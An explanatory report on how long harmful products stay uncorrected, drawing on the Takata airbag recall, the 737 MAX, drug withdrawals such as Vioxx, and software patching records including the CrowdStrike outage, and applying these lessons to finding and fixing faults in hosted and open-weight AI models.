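The Takata recall, the largest auto recall in history, had problems at nearly every stage. Takata was a Japanese supplier whose airbag inflators used ammonium nitrate, which can become unstable after years of heat and humidity. A degraded inflator may burst in a minor collision and send metal fragments into the car.

Takata airbag inflators ruptured in a BMW in 2003 and a Honda in 2004, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Who Are the Victims of Takata's Fraud?*. A congressional timeline, *Takata Airbag Inflator Ruptures* (2014), records that Takata received photographs of the 2004 rupture in June 2005 and judged it an anomaly. Honda issued its first recall in 2008, for 4,000 cars. By 2009 it knew of 11 ruptures and one death. The recalls grew year after year as the explanation of the cause kept changing, until they covered about 67 million inflators in vehicles from 19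 manufacturers. In 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to fraud for giving carmakers false test data.

The detection delay was about four years if measured to the first recall, but more than ten years passed before anybody acted on the true size of the problem. A company can recognise that its product is causing harm and still fix only a tiny part of the problem because it is wrong about which copies are faulty.

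By November 2014, owners had brought in only about 6% of the almost 8 million cars recalled over the previous two years, according to Bloomberg calculations reported in Insurance Journal's *8 Million Cars Recalled for Air Bags; Only 6% Repaired* (2014). There were too few replacement parts, so in 2015 NHTSA took the unusual step of deciding which cars should get them first. Some owners who got early repairs had to return for a second one. Manufacturers had replaced their old Takata inflators with new ones of the same type as a stopgap, and by January 2020 had to recall those too, as NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* explains.

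NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021) counted about 50 million of the 67 million inflators as repaired or otherwise accounted for. By January 2024, GAO put completion at almost 80%. That is higher than in an ordinary recall, but it took nine years of letters, phone calls, home visits and mobile repairs after that 6%. Known US deaths rose from 18 in January 2021 to at least 28 by February 2026, when 225,000 Fiat Chrysler vehicles still had the old airbags (Carrier Management, 2026).

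The completion rate probably understates the danger that remained. Takata inflators become more dangerous as they age, and the unrepaired cars were mostly old, with an average model year of 2007. The last fifth of the cars therefore carried well over a fifth of the total risk. The earlier formula assumes that every copy does equal harm, which isn't true here because the cars that were hardest to reach were also the most dangerous.

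#### What raised the rate

Still, low completion rates can improve. Among 2006 Ford Rangers under a "do not drive" warning, the repair rate rose from 6% in January 2018 to 82% by October, according to NHTSA. NHTSA's *Consumer Alert* reports that a Takata inflator later killed someone in one of the unrepaired Rangers. Letters from state vehicle-licensing departments produced two to three times as many repairs as manufacturers' letters alone, because owners trusted the sender. Australia went furthest by banning unrepaired cars from registration, and it reached 99.9% completion.

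No American state has imposed such a ban for safety recalls in general. NHTSA warns that a ban would hurt poorer households most, since they own more of the older cars. So the gap between roughly 80% and 99.9% partly reflects a choice about whether to compel owners to get repairs, and both options have drawbacks.

### Repairs sent over the air

Manufacturers fix a growning number of recalls by over-the-air update, which owners can receive without going anywhere. Recalls fixed partly or wholly this way covered 4.4 million vehicles in 2025, about 15% of all vehicles recalled that year. NHTSA officials told GAO that these recalls have "very high completion rates" because owners have so little to do, but gave no figure.

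Tesla does most of its recalls by software, so its completion rates give a rough figure for software fixes. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* gives the rate for every recall that reached its eighth quarterly report in 2025, about two years after the remedy. Tesla's five largest recalls on the list covered 1.87 million vehicles, and Tesla announced software updates for all five. Their completion rates ranged from 96.5% to 99.7%, with an overall rate of 98.6%. Rates for the seven smaller Tesla recalls, several of which needed physical repairs, ranged from 69% to 89%.

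Part of the difference between 61% and 98.6% comes from factors other than over-the-air updates. Tesla's cars are mostly young, and its figures had an extra nine months to rise. Toyota had no over-the-air recalls between 2021 and 2025, yet its nine recalls on the same list reached between 91% and 99%. Over-the-air updates may help more with old cars, whose owners rarely visit a dealer, and in the first few weeks after a fix comes out, but a list of rates after two years cannot show either effect.

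The lowest of Tesla's five repair rates was 96.5%, for the 2023 recall of "Full Self-Driving", an AI driver-assistance system. After two years, about 12,700 cars had not received the fix, although their owners only had to keep the car connected and accept the update. A company that owns its whole fleet, as Waymo does with its driverless taxis, does not depend on individual owners to take these steps.

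### Aviation

Airlines have a better record of learning from accidents than any carmaker. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of both the manufacturer and the regulator, investigates serious airline crashes in the United States. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators have flight recorders, so they seldom depend on witnesses alone. Pilots and mechanics can also report near misses confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976. That system later served as a model for databases of AI incidents.

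The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can then issue an airworthiness directive, a legal order that an airline must follow to keep flying the aircraft. The FAA also knows where the aircraft are, because each one is on a national register and has its own maintenance records. An airworthiness directive therefore avoids most of the problems that hold back car recalls, such as having to persuade owners that the recall letter is genuine.

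Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of a US passenger airliner killed more than one person. The aviation industry corrects faults after accidents, but regulators also certify each new design before it carries passengers, and pilots train for failures that hardly any of them will ever see. The safety record is evidence for these practices together, and nobody can say how much of it comes from learning after accidents.

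#### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. The day before, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely, but their report to the maintenance staff left out the most important symptoms.

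On 7 November, only nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to recognise the fault and switch off the motor that MCAS used. Boeing meanwhile began rewriting the software. In December the FAA estimated, in an internal analysis that a House of Representatives committee later made public, that without the software change there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the change.

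On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The pilots had switched off the motor, following the new instructions, but the plane was going too fast for them to move the controls by hand, and they appear to have switched the motor back on. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA did so on 13 March. The planes returned to service in the United States only after the FAA approved the new software in November 2020, more than two years after the first crash.

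It took nine days to trace the first crash to the 737 MAX and issue an order covering every aircraft, so neither detection nor completion was the problem. The order failed because the fix was weak. It relied on pilots to diagnose an unfamiliar fault within seconds while alarms were sounding. The FAA's estimate was probably also much too optimistic, since the next crash came within five months, when fewer than 400 of the planes were in service. The FAA could have grounded the MAX at any point in those months. Grounding it would have cost the airlines a great deal of money, and with only one crash to go on, the case for it looked uncertain.

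### What this means for AI models

The 61% figure has little relevance to hosted models, because providers can update them without needing owners to open letters, take time off work or trust a dealer.

The early years of the Takata case are more relevant. A developer that sees one alarming conversation can treat it as an anomaly, as Takata did. Like Honda, it can also correct far too little, for example by blocking one request when the same fault affects thousands of others. Independent investigators might catch either mistake if they could examine records of what the model did, as crash investigators examine a flight recorder.

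After finding a fault, an AI developer has to decide what to do until a proper fix is ready, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. Rewording the system prompt or warning users is quick, but may be as weak as the FAA's change to the flight manual. Withdrawing the model in the meantime is safer. O'Brien and colleagues feared that companies would hesitate to do that, and the FAA hesitated to ground the plane even though, as a public regulator, it had no sales to lose.

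Vehicle recall rates overstate how many copies of an open-weight model would get fixed. Recalls of child seats, tyres and other equipment are a closer comparison. For recalls from 2021 to 2023, average completion in these categories ranged from about 5% to 40%, compared with 62% to 73% for vehicles. NHTSA attributes the difference mainly to registration, because states record who owns each car and nobody keeps comparable records for child seats. Nobody keeps such a register for downloaded weights either, and anyone who has them can copy them and pass them on. The measures that worked for the Takata recalls, such as home visits and Australia's registration ban, all depended on knowing where the cars were.

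## Drug safety records: how long harm goes unrecognised

By the time a carmaker announces a recall, it usually knows which part is at fault. With medicines, the long delays tend to come earlier, while doctors and regulators work out whether a drug is causing an illness. Drug records therefore provide evidence about the first two steps of a correction, noticing a harm and tracing it to the product.

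### What trials miss

Drug makers test a new medicine on relatively few people before a regulator approves it. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, examined the 498 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median number of people who had taken a medicine before approval was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for "orphan" medicines, which treat rare diseases. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, there is about an 84% chance that none of 1,787 people will have it.

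Trials may also be too short. Under international guidance, drugs for long-term use should be tested in at least 300 people for six months and 100 for a year. Of the 154 ordinary medicines for long-term use, Bouwman and colleagues could confirm that 113 met the one-year standard and 83 met the six-month standard, though the published assessments often left out the six-month figure. A drug that met both standards could still cause a harm that begins in the second year.

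Harm is hardest to spot when a drug modestly raises the rate of an illness that many people get anyway. Suppose 1% of the patients who might take a new painkiller have a heart attack each year, and the drug raises that to 1.4%. A one-year trial with 900 people on the drug and 900 on a placebo (an inactive pill) would, on average, see about 13 heart attacks in the first group and 9 in the second, a gap that chance alone often produces. If a million people then take the drug, it causes 4,000 extra heart attacks a year. But 10,000 of those people would have had one anyway, and nothing about an individual patient shows whether the drug caused the heart attack. The patient's doctor will probably attribute it to age or smoking. Doctors would suspect a drug much sooner if it gave ten people a very rare liver disease, although it would have done far less harm.

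Serious problems often emerge after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 222 new drugs from 2001 through 2010. According to KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals*, 71 of them later left the market, gained a "black box" warning (the agency's strongest) or prompted a public announcement about a new risk.

### From a report to a warning

After approval, regulators depend heavily on voluntary reports. A doctor or patient who suspects a drug tells the regulator or the manufacturer, and the report goes into a database. Analysts then search the database for signals, meaning combinations of drug and illness that turn up more often than they should. One standard measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

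$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

Here $a$ is the number of reports about the drug that mention the illness, and $b$ is the number that do not. $c$ and $d$ are the same counts for all other drugs. If 25 of 500 reports about a drug mention liver failure, compared with 1% of reports about other drugs, the ratio is 5, and an analyst would look more closely.

A signal is only a reason to investigate. The FDA publishes new signals every quarter, and its *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* stresses that a drug's appearance on the list does not mean it causes the illness. After evaluating a signal, the FDA may do nothing, gather more data, change the drug's label, require the manufacturer to manage the risk, or suspend or end sales.

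Most drug safety signals lead to a label change. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) followed 603 signals that the FDA published between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021, the agency had resolved 413 of them. It took action on 322 of those, including 319 label changes. Evaluation can take years. The FDA had resolved 93% of the signals that were at least three years old, but only 20% of the 204 newer ones.

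Unexpected harms also take longer to become signals. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* looked at six drugs. Signals appeared within 2 to 10 months for reactions the label mentioned at launch, but took 19 to 44 months for those it did not, such as suicidal behaviour in people taking the anti-smoking drug varenicline. Six drugs are too few to prove much, but it is plausible that doctors are quicker to report reactions listed on the label.

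Most reactions never reach the database. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) combined 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions researchers found by searching intensively with those that had been reported. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%. At 94%, there are about 17 reactions for every one reported, so three reports of a new reaction may mean about 50 cases.

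No single multiplier can convert reports into actual reactions for every drug, though. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) compared the number of reports the FDA received with the number of reactions expected from each drug's use. For statins, which lower cholesterol, people reported from about 0.01% of some reactions to 44% of others. The number of reports is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a drug is doing.

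### From the first report to withdrawal

The most drastic correction is to withdraw a drug from the market. In *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015) identified 95 drugs withdrawn in at least one country because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 were first withdrawn within a year of the first reported death, and 12 more in the second year. The other 38 (47%) took longer. The delays did not get shorter over 60 years.

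Countries also disagreed about whether to withdraw the same drug. The first recorded death from the painkiller metamizole was in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974, but Sweden brought it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999. Other countries kept it on sale with a changed label.

A larger review by the same three researchers covers 462 medicines withdrawn between 1953 and 2013 because of adverse reactions of any kind. The median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal in any country was six years, and the middle half of the delays ranged from one to 15 years. Reports of reactions appeared sooner for newer drugs, but the time from report to withdrawal did not shorten consistently. Only 43 of the 462 medicines were withdrawn worldwide.

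For drugs launched after 1960 the median was three years, but part of this apparent improvement is an artefact of when the review ended. A drug launched in 2005 can appear in a review that ends in 2013 only if it was withdrawn within eight years, so the slow cases from recent decades are missing.

The six years start with the first published report, so they leave out any harm that happened before anyone wrote about it. They also include the time that regulators and manufacturers spent deciding what to do, so they are not purely a detection delay. The first report was often one doctor's suspicion about one patient, and a regulator that withdrew every drug on that basis would remove many good ones.

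*Worldwide withdrawal of medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) identified 353 withdrawn medicines and gave a shorter median delay of one year, but only for the 40 medicines withdrawn from every country where they had been on sale. These were probably the clearest cases, since 27 involved deaths and manufacturers themselves started about two-thirds of the withdrawals. The 40 exclude any drug that one country banned while another only changed the label. The review also left out drugs launched before 1950, some of which had very long delays. One year is therefore roughly how long withdrawal took when nearly everybody came to agree, and six years is the better guide to withdrawn drugs in general.

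### Whether new powers made the FDA faster

Part of the delay might come from weak regulators. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006) found that the FDA lacked authority to require certain studies of drugs already on sale and had no clear criteria for when to act. The office that monitored drugs after approval could only advise the office that had approved them, and its managers did not systematically track what happened to its recommendations. The monitoring office had eight directors in ten years.

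The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 gave the agency power to order studies after approval and to impose label changes if negotiations with the manufacturer failed. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues examined whether safety actions came sooner after the law passed, in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (JAMA Internal Medicine, December 2025). They followed all 560 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019 until the end of 2024, and counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings and safety announcements. The FDA took at least one such action on 130 of the drugs (23%).

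The main result is inconclusive. Within five years of approval, the FDA had acted on 21% of the drugs from before the reform and 14% of those from after it, but the lower share could reflect either safer drugs or slower regulators. After adjusting for differences between the drugs, Doernberg and colleagues estimated that the time to the first action was 60% shorter after the reform, with a 95% confidence interval from 85% shorter to 7% longer. That interval includes both no effect and a very large one, so the difference is not statistically significant, but neither is it evidence that the reform did nothing.

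The difference was clearer among the 91 drugs that had an action within five years, where the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. This comparison leaves out every drug whose problems took longer to surface, and other things changed over the same period. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that the researchers emphasised the study was not designed to show cause. Even if the reform caused the whole drop, patients were still typically taking these drugs for nearly two years before the first action.

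The number of users also affects how long harm goes unrecognised. Among drugs approved after October 2013, the time to a first safety action was about eight times as long for orphan drugs as for other drugs, probably because so few people take them. A popular chatbot has many users, who provide plenty of cases to learn from, but this also means that many people are exposed to any harm before it is recognised.

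### Vioxx

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) shows how a company and a regulator can see a possible sign of harm early and still take years to agree on its cause. The FDA approved it in May 1999 for arthritis and other pain, after a faster, six-month review granted because the drug might cause fewer stomach problems than existing ones. About 5,000 patients had taken it in trials, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes, according to the agency's Senate testimony, *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D.* (Kweder, 2004).

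The warning came in 2000 from another trial, in which Merck compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The trial was mainly meant to count stomach problems, but people on Vioxx had about five times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen. Merck said this was because naproxen protects the heart. Without a placebo group, researchers could not tell whether naproxen was preventing heart attacks or Vioxx was causing them. The trial had no such group because it would have left people with rheumatoid arthritis without pain relief for months.

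The FDA changed the label in April 2002 to describe the possible risk. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (2004), Graham, an FDA safety scientist, objected that the agency had kept the new text out of the "Warnings" section. He also told the senators that the change had "absolutely no effect" on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after about 80 million people had taken it. The decisive evidence came from a placebo-controlled trial of whether the drug prevented growths in the colon, which *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* calls "an unexpected source". The trial showed a higher risk of heart attack and stroke after 18 months of use.

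Merck's placebo-controlled trials, pooled by the date when their data became available, suggest that it could have acted sooner:

| Data available by | Rate of death or a clot-related event such as a heart attack, relative to placebo (95% confidence interval) | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 (0.93–5.81) | Naproxen comparison published the month before |
| June 2001 | 1.35 (1.00–1.96) | FDA advisers review the heart risk during 2001 |
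| April 2002 | 1.39 (1.07–1.80) | FDA changes the label |
| September 2004 | 1.43 (1.16–1.76) | Merck withdraws the drug |

The estimate hardly changed after June 2001, and more than three further years of data mostly made it more certain. The table was compiled with hindsight and includes unpublished results that outsiders could not see. At the end of 2000, the evidence from placebo comparisons alone was still weak. Merck did pool its trials at the time, but its analyses found either no added risk or a risk only in comparison with naproxen.

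Kweder defended the wait on the grounds that studies of ordinary patients disagreed with one another, and that only long placebo-controlled trials could reliably separate the drug's effect from those of smoking, diabetes and high blood pressure. That is a good argument for running the trials, but a weaker one for leaving the drug on general sale while they ran. Once Merck accepted the result, it acted within days, contacting the FDA on 27 September and announcing the withdrawal on the 30th. Almost all of the delay was therefore in recognising the cause.

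### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Faults in medical devices that contain AI, such as software that reads scans, have been recognised much sooner than harm from drugs. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee and colleagues checked 950 FDA-authorised devices against the agency's recall records and found 182 recalls, involving 60 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, followed by a device that stopped working or worked too slowly. Most of the recalled devices had not been tested on patients before they reached the market.

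These figures do not show that people recognise AI harms faster than drug harms in general. A device recall may involve only a software correction, whereas withdrawing a drug is a last resort. Many of the devices were too new for slow recalls to have happened, and the same bias makes the harms of recent drugs seem to be recognised faster than they are. The count also includes faults unrelated to the AI. Wrong measurements are easy to trace, because a second measurement or a puzzled radiologist can expose them. A clinical trial would probably have revealed some of these faults, so the early recalls partly support more testing before sale.

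### What a chatbot provider can see

A company that hosts a chatbot has records that no drug maker has. It can store conversations along with the time and the model version, so it can see what its product did without waiting for a doctor to file a report. It also knows how many people used each version. It can give a new version to a random sample of users and compare them with the rest, which is in effect a randomised trial larger than any drug maker could afford. If a model starts recommending wrong drug doses, a provider that searches its logs could find out within days.

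Better records seem to speed up detection for drugs as well. For about 3,900 safety signals published between 1986 and 2020, the median time from the first report in the World Health Organization's global database to publication was about nine years. The median was two or three years where the reports were well documented.

But some harms happen outside the conversation. A user may come to depend on a chatbot and stop seeing friends, or a chatbot may reinforce a delusion until the user is hospitalised. In the logs, the provider might see only somebody who writes often and seems pleased with the answers. A deluded user is unlikely to complain about a chatbot that agrees with the delusion, and the provider does not see the hospital record.

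Like heart attacks, delusions and loneliness affect many people anyway. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 25,000 would develop a psychotic illness in a given year without it, and the chatbot raises that number by 10%. If someone could count the cases and knew how many to expect, the extra 2,500 would be far too many to attribute to chance. But comparing heavy users with light users could give the wrong answer, because becoming ill may lead people to use a chatbot more. Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids that problem, but reveals the harm only if the provider tracks users' health for long enough. In Merck's last trial, the added risk emerged only after 18 months. AI companies often replace a model sooner than that, so a harm that builds up over two years of daily use could result from several versions, none of them used for long enough to reveal it.

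## Software patching records: how long known flaws stay open

Merck took years to accept that Vioxx caused heart attacks. A software company can often confirm the cause of a security flaw within days and write a fix within weeks, but many computers keep running the faulty version long afterwards. Patching records are therefore mostly evidence about the fourth step of a correction, getting the fix to every copy. They are a closer match for AI than car recalls are, because the product and the fix are both software and owners don't have to take anything to a workshop.

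### The life of a flaw

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended, such as read private files or take over the computer. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker privately, but an attacker who finds it first can use it in secret, and the maker may learn of it only by investigating a break-in. Security specialists call such a flaw a zero-day because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

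The next steps are disclosure, when the flaw becomes public, and the patch, a corrected version of the program. Makers try to release both on the same day, because if news of the flaw gets out first, attackers can learn about it before owners can fix it. Releasing a patch is also risky, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed, then target anyone who has not installed the new one. A kettle recall does not have this risk, because announcing a new handle does not make the old ones more dangerous.

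The last stage is installation, which happens separately on every computer. Until the owner installs the patch, attackers can still use the flaw there.

### How many known flaws organisations fix

Most flaws never lead to an attack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists those that have in its public Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three requirements for listing a flaw: an official identification number, reliable evidence that attackers have used or tried to use it, and a clear remedy, usually a patch. In February 2026 the catalog held 1,517 of the roughly 315,000 flaws on public record, according to Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation*. Owners of affected systems have more reason to fix these flaws quickly than almost any others, and a fix exists for nearly all of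 them.

Even so, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws on their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, counted from when an organisation detected the flaw. The data came from more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, which also gives the starting point for the 43 days. The median presumably covers only the flaws that were fully fixed.

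Organisations probably tried at least as hard as before, despite the fall from 38% to 26%. The median number of listed flaws an organisation needed to patch rose from 11 to 16, and 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 are both about four. Multiplying an overall rate by a median is crude, but the result suggests that a typical organisation completely fixed about as many listed flaws as before and fell behind because there were more of them.

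Verizon's researchers suspect such a limit. In a passage quoted by the security company runZero, they say that even the best organisations fix only 30–40% of cases in the first week after detection, and that this may be close to the most any patching process can achieve. If so, the formula used earlier is too simple for a product with many faults. It treats each fault separately, but the same few people have to install all the patches, so every new fault also lengthens the patch lag for the others.

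#### Nine days or 43

Some of the data behind Verizon's figures came from Qualys, a company that sells patching tools. Abbasi's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days in Qualys's records, which seems to contradict the rise to 43 days in Verizon's figures.

The most likely explanation is that the two companies count different things, though neither says so explicitly. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately, while Verizon counts a flaw as fixed only when an organisation has fixed it everywhere. Suppose a company has the same flaw on 100 computers. It patches 60 laptops by day nine, 39 more machines over the next month, and the remaining server on day 43. The median machine is patched within nine days, but the company takes 43 days to fix the flaw everywhere. If it never patches the server, it has not fully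 fixed the flaw, even though 99 of its 100 machines are patched.

| Measure | What it counts | Previous year | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully fixed (Verizon) | One flaw across a whole organisation | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a full fix (Verizon) | One flaw across a whole organisation | 32 days | 43 days |
| Median time from detection to closure (Qualys) | One flaw on one machine | 9 days | 9 days |
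| Fixed before CISA listed the flaw (Qualys) | One flaw on one machine | 16.6% | 12.1% |
| Still open 28 days after listing (Qualys) | One flaw on one machine | 27% | 35% |

The last row comes from a survival curve, which plots the share of cases still open against the time since CISA listed the flaw. In 2025 the curve fell quickly and then flattened, with about 9% of cases, or some 47 million, still open. Abbasi sees no near-term way to close them. The number of cases open at day 28 rose from 31 million to 184 million over four years. Qualys says its records grew partly because they cover more organisations, so the rise overstates how much patching has worsened.

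The Qualys count is closer to the completion rate used for cars, and by that measure software does well. Owners had fixed about 65% of cases four weeks after listing, whereas carmakers needed about 15 months to repair 61% of recalled vehicles. Verizon's stricter count may be more useful for break-ins, because a single unpatched server can let an attacker into the whole network. For AI, the more useful measure likewise depends on the fault. Correcting 91% of the copies of a model that gives bad medical advice removes roughly 91% of the harm, but somebody who wants a model's help to build a weapon needs only one uncorrected copy.

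#### Which machines stay unpatched

Delays vary widely by type of machine. Qualys examined 52 listed flaws and found that the median time to close a flaw was typically under 14 days on laptops and other users' computers, which often get patches automatically. The medians for servers and network equipment were often months. One flaw in Cisco's networking software took 232 days, and one in Oracle's WebLogic, which runs business applications, took 125.

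Administrators delay patches because patching a server may mean taking a hospital's records or a bank's payments offline, and because a patch can break other programs that depend on the old version. They test it first, get approval and wait for a scheduled maintenance period. They also lose track of some machines. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in a widely used programming toolkit, the median time to closure was 49 days but the average was 266, because a minority of machines took so long. That pattern casts some doubt on the idea of a fixed speed limit, which seems to apply to patching that waits for people and much less to machines that update themselves.

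### Attacks that begin before the patch

Attackers now exploit flaws much sooner than they did in 2018. That year, they first used a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch came out, according to Google's figures in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, estimates that the latest average is seven days before the patch comes out.

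The figure can be negative because the count starts on the day the patch comes out. An attack ten days later counts as +10 and an attack ten days earlier as −10. A negative average does not by itself show that most attacks come before the patch. If attackers first use three flaws ten days after their patches and a fourth 58 days before its patch, the average is

$$\frac{10 + 10 + 10 - 58}{4} = -7$$

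However, early attacks do seem common. Of the 52 flaws Qualys studied, attackers had used 26 before anyone disclosed them, in one case 182 days before. Qualys chose flaws with complete attack histories, which tends to favour famous ones, so the share among all listed flaws may be lower. All these averages also leave out flaws with no known attacks, which are the great majority.

Even instant installation of a zero-day's patch comes too late for the first victims, but it can still protect everyone attackers have not reached. Qualys worked through the example of Follina, a Windows flaw that let a booby-trapped Word document run an attacker's commands. The average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable computers, and attackers used Follina for 30 days before its disclosure, which makes 400 × 30 = 12,000 computer-days of exposure (the earlier formula without the harm rate). About 20,800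 more built up after disclosure as organisations slowly dealt with the problem, and about 15 of the 400 computers were still vulnerable a year later. About 63% of the exposure therefore came after the flaw was public, so quicker installation would have removed a good part of it.

The harm rate probably changed as well. Before disclosure, a few state-backed groups used Follina against chosen targets, such as Tibetan organisations. Later, ordinary criminals and ransomware gangs used it too, so a computer still unpatched after six months faced a different and much larger set of attackers. Something similar could happen with a fault in an AI model if more people learn how to trigger it from a published description.

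A patch also does not remove an intruder who already has access. Kutscher describes malicious software on network devices that often survives repairs and restarts, and has stayed in place for nearly 400 days. An owner could install the patch and count the flaw as fixed while the attacker is still on the device.

#### How AI changes the race

AI helps attackers find and exploit flaws, and it helps developers find and patch them. Verizon says in its press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that AI is speeding up attacks from months to hours. Its report also found that criminals mostly used AI to build tools for well-known techniques, and that under 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware it observed involved rare ones. Kutscher blamed most breaches in 2025 on human and organisational failings, and did not consider it the year when breaches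 became a direct result of AI.

Defenders will probably get fixes sooner but have more patches to install. If a developer finds and fixes ten times as many flaws, users who update immediately are safer. But a hospital that can install only four patches a month benefits little, and attackers can study the patches it hasn't installed to find weaknesses in its systems.

In June 2026, CISA (2026) responded by ordering federal civilian agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws sooner and put off the rest. The deadline depends on whether the machine is open to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. If all four apply, the agency has three days to patch and must check whether anyone has already broken in. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*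 reports that at one large agency only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day limit, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the CISA section responsible for the list, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The agencies have until 7 December 2026 to comply, so there are no results yet.

### Automatic updates

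The best patching records come from programs that update themselves. In *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (2009), Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei used Google's web server logs to measure which browser versions people ran. Three weeks after a new release, 97% of Chrome users had it, because Chrome downloaded updates in the background without asking. Firefox, which asked the user first, reached 85%. Apple's Safari reached 53%, and Opera, which required a full installation for each update, reached 24%. Chrome was new and its users may have been unusually keen on technology, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between Chrome and Opera.

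Phone updates reach fewer devices when owners can choose whether to install them. In January 2025, about four months after releasing iOS 18, Apple reported that 68% of all iPhones were running it, as were 76% of those introduced in the previous four years. Some people put off a major new version like this because they dislike change or worry about an old battery, so the figures may not apply to small security fixes. Still, they suggest that an update requiring a tap and a restart misses many more people than one that installs without their noticing.

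#### CrowdStrike

Automatic updates spread mistakes as efficiently as they spread fixes. CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches business computers for signs of attack, and CrowdStrike frequently sends it small files describing new attack techniques. On 19 July 2024, one of these files made Falcon try to read a 21st item from a list of 20. Falcon crashed, and because it has deep access to Windows, Windows crashed too. CrowdStrike had tested the file, but a bug in the checking software let it pass.

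CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update file after 78 minutes, but by then the file had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled some 7,000 flights. The repair took more than a week because many of the computers crashed again every time they started, before they could download the correction. Somebody had to start each of these in a special mode and delete the file by hand, often after looking up a long encryption key. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows installations were back online by 25 July and about 99% by 29 July.

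Some customers had set Falcon to stay one or two versions behind, so that others would run into any problems first. This did not help, because the setting covered the program and not the small files. CrowdStrike had also sent the file to everybody at once. If it had sent the file to 1% of computers first and waited an hour, about 85,000 machines would have crashed rather than 8.5 million. The company has since begun to release these files in stages.

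For a hosted AI model, a short staged release allows little extra harm and gives the provider a chance to catch a fix that makes things worse. In the earlier example, where a faulty model caused 100 harms a day, giving the fix to 1% of users for one day before everyone else would allow about 99 extra harms. A crashed computer is obvious within minutes, but if an update makes a model's medical advice slightly worse, a day's trial on 1% of users might reveal nothing. The provider would then send the bad fix to everybody with more confidence than before.

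Undoing a bad update is also easier for a hosted model, because users' computers keep working and the provider can restore the previous version on its servers. But the provider cannot reverse what the model did in the meantime, such as the emails an AI agent sent or the files it deleted.

### Which AI uses resemble which case

Someone who uses a chatbot through its website or app is in much the same position as a Chrome user, or a slightly better one, because they get the corrected model with their next message even if they have not updated the app in a year.

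A business that builds its own product on a hosted model may be closer to the hospital with the unpatched server. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic let these customers pin a model, which means choosing a dated version that stays the same until the provider retires it. A customer may have spent months testing its instructions on one version, and a new version that is no worse overall can still break its product. For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, released three months apart, to write short programs and return only the code. The share that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version put formatting marks around the code. A person would barely notice the marks, but software that ran the code automatically would fail.

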